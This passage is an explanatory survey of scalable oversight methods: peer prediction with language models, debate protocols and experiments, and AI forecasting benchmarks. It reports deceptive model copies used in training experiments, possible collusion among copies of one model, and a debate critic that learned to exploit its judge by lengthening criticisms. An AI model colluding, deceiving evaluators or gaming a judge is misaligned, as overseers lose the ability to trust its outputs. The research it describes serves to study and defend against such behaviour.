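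Suppose a large crowd tests one stone, which is glass, so 80% of the instruments show "glass". People with that result predict that 38% will report it, and the others predict 22%. The average prediction is 34.3%, so "glass" scores ln(0.80/0.343) = +0.85, while "real" scores −1.17. If the stone had been real, "glass" would have scored −0.19 and "real" +0.07. Someone whose instrument shows "glass" still thinks the stone is probably real, with a probability of 69%, but expects to score +0.13 for reporting "glass" and −0.31 for reporting "real".

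Prelec's proof assumes a common prior and so many respondents that no single answer noticeably changes each answer's share. Coordinating on the catalogue number gains nothing here, because everyone would predict the unanimous answer, so it would be no more common than predicted. If predictions have less weight than answers, a group could do better by agreeing to answer "real" and predict that hardly anyone will. People would find this pact hard to keep, because each member would gain by predicting honestly. Copies of one AI model might find it easier, since they tend to answer alike.

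### Peer prediction with language models

In slides for a talk on their work, Qiu and colleagues motivate the method with a puzzle that illustrates how better-informed people can often predict the answers of the less informed, but not the reverse. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, not the obvious 3, because travelling around the circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 has little reason to expect anyone to say 4.

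In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters, and the scoring did not use known correct answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a model judge's ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the expert.

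The researchers also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. A model judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it tended to improve as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out Bob's answer without Alice's help, so her answer hardly affects its forecast. A weak expert has to rely on her answer, so a misleading one makes its forecast worse and lowers her score more.

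The more detailed results are less regular. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model competed, an expert with 7 billion parameters favoured the honest copy on 81% of questions, although the copies were only about a fifth of its size. An expert with 3 billion parameters favoured the honest copy on only 44% of questions when the copies had 7 billion.

Separating honest from deceptive answers is also easier than separating right from wrong ones. For participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlations between score and correctness were:

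| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be small, but that doesn't explain the change of sign. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. A developer who picked an expert of the wrong size would train the model towards errors. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert on a small set of questions with known answers, which assumes that the same expert is best for the other questions.

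The correlation between the average score and the accuracy also varied by subject. Across topics within mathematics it was 0.80, within the humanities 0.02, and within general knowledge −0.56.

An expert with 7 billion parameters scored honest participants higher than deceptive ones when one of the four participants was deceptive, but did the reverse when two or three were. A much smaller expert usually still scored honest participants higher, so the method is more than a majority vote. Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against collusion, however.

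They also acknowledge that Alice gains nothing by revealing a fact that has no bearing on anyone else's answer. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to learn what only the strongest AI knows. Their remedy is a large and varied group, in which Alice can never be sure that only she has the information. They prove that such a group also makes honesty approximately optimal when priors differ moderately. But in the slides they call this remedy for private knowledge and collusion more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

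### Keeping a report out of its own answer key

A self-resolving mechanism scores participants against an answer drawn from their own reports. For example, a market might pay early forecasters according to how close their forecasts were to that of a later, better-informed forecaster. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses what happens when a report can influence the answer used to score it. Della Penna's rule is that advice may affect the decision but not the label that determines the adviser's payment.

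In one of his examples, there are two hidden yes-or-no facts, and a separate group of advisers reports on each. Every adviser is right with the same probability, independently of the others. The mechanism takes a majority vote on each fact and announces whether exactly one of the two is true. If everyone's payment depends on this shared announcement, a single report matters only when the rest of the group is tied, and ties become rare as the group grows. Della Penna's alternative pays each adviser for matching the majority of the others in the same group. If advisers are right 80% of the time and payments range from $0 to $1, honesty gains them:

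| Advisers per fact | Paid on the shared announcement | Paid for matching the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most $0.15 | $0.48 |
| 21 | at most $0.002 | $0.60 |

In the second scheme, a report doesn't affect the answer it is scored against, but advisers are still paid for agreeing. If all 21 advisers in a group always say "yes", each earns the full dollar, compared with about 80 cents for honest reports. The scheme also relies on the advisers' errors being independent. Models trained on similar text may share a misconception, and an adviser who recognizes it as false would then earn more by repeating it.

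Della Penna also calculates how much influence an adviser can have over the label before honesty is no longer guaranteed to pay best. Suppose honesty is worth at least $10 more than any lie, payments vary by up to $100, and the adviser's influence and the evaluator's biases together shift the label's probabilities by at most 0.04. The advantage of honesty can then shrink by 2 × $100 × 0.04 = $8, leaving as little as $2. If the adviser also stands to gain $5 by steering the decision, multiplying every payment by more than 2.5 makes honesty the better choice again. But if the possible shift is 0.05, the guarantee fails at any level of payment, because raising the payments can increase the reward for manipulation as fast as the reward for honesty. The remedy is to obtain the label another way, such as through a hidden test, an unpredictable audit or a proxy question that does resolve.

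### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A judge who can't check a large claim may still be able to check small parts of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other before a human judge, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. The judge needs to examine only the part of the claim that the debaters end up disputing.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and says there are 98 primes below 512 and 75 above. The true numbers are 97 and 75. Because Alice's two figures must add up to 173, at least one must be wrong, and Bob points to the first. She then splits her count for that half, and so on. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks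 whether it is prime. The judge has done ten additions and one check, instead of testing about a thousand numbers. If Alice had claimed 172, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how much this adds, treating the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time. If one AI supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters and polynomially many turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

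The judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation of about a million elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the position of one he disputes, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus the disputed step's result and two inputs, which are one bit each, for 23 bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows at most logarithmically with the question's length.

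Debate can therefore help with a subtle fault in a program, but it can't reveal a hidden state that leaves no trace. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. In the guarded room, if a perfect photograph produces the same footage as the diamond, two debaters who have only the footage can't settle which one the camera filmed. In an early experiment, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change their values.

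### Flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem called obfuscated arguments, which arises when that power is limited. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in any of a million ranges. Bob runs a fast test and learns that the number is not prime, so at least one of her million claims must be false. To identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, which may be beyond any existing computer. If the rules require him to point to a false claim, he can only guess, and Alice will almost certainly win.

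*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but changes who has to find the error. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and Alice has to choose one and say whether his figure is too high or too low. In the factor example, Bob can give each range a small chance of containing a factor. Together these chances are large enough to defeat the argument, and Alice can't show that any one of them is wrong.

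An honest Alice can lose in the same way if her argument depends on very small differences in probability. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that the protocol gives no answer, rather than a false one, when an argument is unstable. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected.

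The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick has about a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one would overturn the claim's majority, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 1 in 50. He may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

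If checking a paper requires dividing its claim in the same way, for three levels in all, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 290 repetitions would catch a false answer 99% of the time, whereas the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's, and he could count on winning only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from the judge's answers to questions.

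This limit matters most for chains of reasoning in which every step must be right. If a single false step among a thousand makes the conclusion false, checking one step at random has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

### The judge's verdict

The theorems treat the judge's answers to the smallest questions as correct by definition. Debate then reaches the conclusion those answers would imply if the judge could examine every part of the argument. That conclusion is true only if the judge is right about the small parts. For example, a judge who always mistakes a certain kind of glass for diamond will still do so after a perfect debate.

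Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and about half started with a false general belief about it. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong statement half the time, did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A confidence-weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

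These are improvements, but a judge who is right 58% of the time on a two-way choice is still a poor source of grades. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Discussion among judges could also make their answers worse. In panels of similar judges, those in a minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while in diverse panels they gave up wrong answers more often.

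*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, raising a combined measure of accuracy on right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when there was a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from having one independent critic.

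Training makes judging harder because the debaters learn what convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

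The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which leaves less room to explain a complicated error. They used the correct answers only for measurement, but without those answers, nobody could have identified when training on the judge's verdicts alone began to make the model worse.

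## Forecasting records and proxy questions

A debate judge can be wrong, and so can most of a panel of advisers. Questions about next month avoid this problem because events settle them, and nobody knows the answers when the AI makes its forecasts. Unlike in the experiments that withheld true answers from training, an AI can score well here by predicting people's opinions only to the extent that those people turn out to be right.

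### A live tournament

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI programs ("bots") forecast real events. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. The organisers launched a question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. Each question had written criteria for what would count as each answer. For example, one question was about the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which the organisers resolved as $4.103 using government figures.

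Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, answered 100 questions drawn at random from the bots' list. They had three days for each question, and the bots could not see their forecasts. They competed as a team against the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on such a question is

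100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

If the bots gave 0.5 to the actual outcome and the professionals gave it 0.6, the bots score −18. The averages so far, the last of them from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
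| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, since the 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest advantage for either side was still possible. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots were close to parity.

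People and bots also compete on a single leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents.

### ForecastBench and the market price

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest by filling in templates from databases. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) clearly beat every model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*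 reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every year. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the use of a fixed human baseline to judge AI systems. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters and so has an interest in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

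Another objection concerns the questions from markets, which come with the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August 2026, of whom 442 had scored worse than a program that repeated the price would have. None had beaten the price by more than luck could explain across so many comparisons. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore doesn't prove that a system has found out anything people didn't already know, which would require beating the price.

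### Questions that drop out

The tournament's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench asks each of its database questions for eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead. Its first three-year forecasts come due in 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034, so all its results so far are for forecasts made less than three years ahead.

The filters remove most vague questions, but some of those that get through turn out to be unusable. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 spring questions, or 9%. Annulments could bias the results if surprising events are more likely than expected ones to leave a question's criteria unclear.

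Conditional questions produce no score if their condition fails. ForecastBench instead pairs two questions, A and B, and asks for the probability of every combination, such as "A and not B". These combinations always resolve, and one can calculate the probability of B given A from them. But the score hardly depends on this conditional probability when A is unlikely. If A has a probability of 0.01, changing the probability of B given A from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the forecast for "A and B" only from 0.009 to 0.001. If 0.9 was right, the change raises the expected Brier penalty on that forecast by 0.000064.

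When a question resolves can also depend on its answer, as it did with the radium atoms. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. Correctly forecasting a lawsuit would earn him many points soon, but the question would probably take years to resolve as "no", and he expected not to care about his points by then. He therefore had a reason to forecast a lawsuit regardless of what he believed.

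Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should, to protect that average, skip every question whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. This holds even if they know the probability exactly, because their expected penalty is above 0.16. Metaculus discourages this by ranking bots on their total score, and ForecastBench does so by filling in missing forecasts.

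Even the questions that remain don't represent what people want to know. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Half of ForecastBench's question bank once came from two templates about armed conflict and unrest. Karger and colleagues reduce that imbalance by drawing about equally from each source, but a good average score is still weak evidence of how well an AI would forecast a question unlike any in the bank.

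### Answers that leak

Live tournaments are slow, so researchers often backtest a model on past events that happened after its training data ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how backtest questions can reveal their own answers. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A model that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another were easy for reasons like this.

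Some benchmarks use questions that a language model writes from news reports. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

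Search engines leak answers too. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, though the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Models may also find human forecasts of the same event and copy them.

Paleka and colleagues say that these shortcuts make published results hard to trust, but they don't claim to have proved that the results are too high. Live tournaments avoid most of the leaks, but two other problems affect them too.

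Forecasting records can mislead when many questions depend on the same hidden fact, such as who wins an election. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether every event in a long series has a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. Forecasting 1/2 every time gives an average logarithmic penalty of 0.69. Always forecasting 2/3 gives 0.64 if the probability is 2/3 and 0.87 if it is 1/3, which is worse on average. But in a contest with many entrants, some will always forecast 2/3 and others 1/3, and one of these groups will beat those who forecast 1/2. The top of a leaderboard may therefore include overconfident systems that were lucky. Metaculus reduces this problem by picking its bot team on separate questions, though these cover the same months.

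The other problem is that organisers sometimes record the wrong answer. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability of what will be recorded, which can differ from the probability of the event. If organisers record the wrong answer 5% of the time, an event with a 1% probability has a 5.9% chance of being recorded as "yes", so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 5.9%.

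### Checks before anything resolves

Related forecasts can contradict one another long before any of them resolves. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn ten rules of probability into tests. One of them is

F(P) × F(Q | P) = F(P and Q),

where F is the model's forecast and F(Q | P) is its forecast for Q if P happens. Suppose a model gives a company a 0.5 chance of listing its shares this year, a 0.4 chance of the price rising in the first week if it does, and a 0.3 chance of both. The product is 0.2, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The test works even if the company never lists and the conditional question never resolves.

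The researchers measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They counted a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. They tested OpenAI's o1-mini and other models from 2024 on questions from forecasting sites and from news reports. They also measured how strongly each model's inconsistency correlated with its Brier score once the events had resolved:

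| Rule | o1-mini's violations, sites | o1-mini's violations, news | Correlation with Brier score, sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The conditional rule above | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "P and Q" stays within its coherent interval | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" plus "P and Q" equals P plus Q | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
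| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate. Consistency on the conditional rule best predicted accuracy, perhaps partly because a forecaster can't satisfy that rule by saying 50% to everything, which is enough to pass the test on P and "not P". But the sample was small, and the models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy may come from stronger models being better at all of these tasks.

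Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers until they agree. It improved on the consistency rules it was built to satisfy, but didn't reliably improve on other consistency rules or in accuracy, as measured by its Brier score.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election to show how correcting inconsistent forecasts can make one of them worse. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible because any win by 5% is also a win by 1%. The smallest correction makes both forecasts 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right before the correction and is now wrong. The total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025, in line with de Finetti's argument, but the model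 will score worse on a benchmark that includes only the 1% margin.

They tested several remedies on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search, using ForecastBench questions and related ones that another model wrote. The forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed a total of 1 by about 0.22. The changes were:

| Remedy | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Inconsistency |
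|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | none left |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | roughly halved |
| A second model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | down by more than 80% |

The second model read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. Without the reasoning, its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from pooling the evidence behind related forecasts, and the contradictions are useful mainly for identifying which forecasts to re-examine.

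### When a proxy works

Consistency is one example of a proxy, something that can be scored now in place of something that can't. ForecastBench uses another for market questions that have not yet resolved. It scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. Let Z be the crowd's forecast on the day of scoring. A forecaster who reports p then expects a penalty of

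(p − mean of Z)² + variance of Z,

so the best report is whatever the forecaster expects the crowd to say. This is the same as an honest forecast only if the forecaster expects the crowd to be neither too high nor too low on average. That is reasonable if the crowd will soon have all the forecaster's information and will use it well.

If the crowd will stay wrong in a way the forecaster can predict, the proxy rewards the forecaster for repeating the crowd's mistake, just as an evaluation simulator is rewarded for repeating an evaluator's predictable mistakes. Karger and colleagues point out that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears, and ForecastBench replaces these forecasts with the outcome once it is known. For a question about the year 2100, that correction would come too late to be useful.

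A short-term event can also stand in for a long-term one. The two are related by

P(target) = P(target | proxy) × P(proxy) + P(target | no proxy) × (1 − P(proxy)).

When an evaluator scores forecasts on a proxy question, the scores test only the probability assigned to the proxy. To learn anything about the target, the evaluator also needs the probability of the target if the proxy is true and the probability if it is false. Both must come from another source and still hold in the case at hand.

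People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress such heartbeats. Suppose 97% of patients with few irregular heartbeats survive the following year, compared with 90% of those with many. If a drug suppresses the irregular heartbeats in 95% of patients, we would expect nearly 97% to survive. But the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. The survival figures for untreated patients no longer applied because the drugs were dangerous. A forecaster who predicted that the drugs would suppress irregular heartbeats would have scored very well, but those forecasts would have been no guide to who survived.

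Evaluators also use short-term forecasting skill as a proxy for long-term forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues warn that the two may not be correlated. Backtests can't settle this for new models, because the time between the end of a model's training data and the present is usually short and has been shrinking.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments work poorly for the largest risks, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. It recommends also scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgements, for example through reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters are rewarded for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, they have a reason to converge on the most accurate answer, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*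 explains. As with other forms of peer prediction, they could also converge on a shared mistake.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule, but notes that they were predicting the answers of separately recruited superforecasters, not one another's. The experiment therefore shows that a good outside panel can replace the outcome as a scoring standard. It is weaker evidence about groups whose members have only each other to predict.

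In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. This is closer to the intended use, since nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy a government didn't adopt. For the same reason, agreement between the teams can't show that either was right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates of the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100, according to how well they predicted the others:

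| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Subject experts | 1.1% | 32% |

It suggests that the people who predicted others best may also have understood the opposing arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so if most participants thought extinction unlikely, those who shared that view would have predicted the others well without understanding anyone's arguments.

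The question of whether humanity will go extinct by 2100 can only be scored "no", because nobody would be left to record a "yes". No later outcome can therefore fully decide between the high and low estimates.
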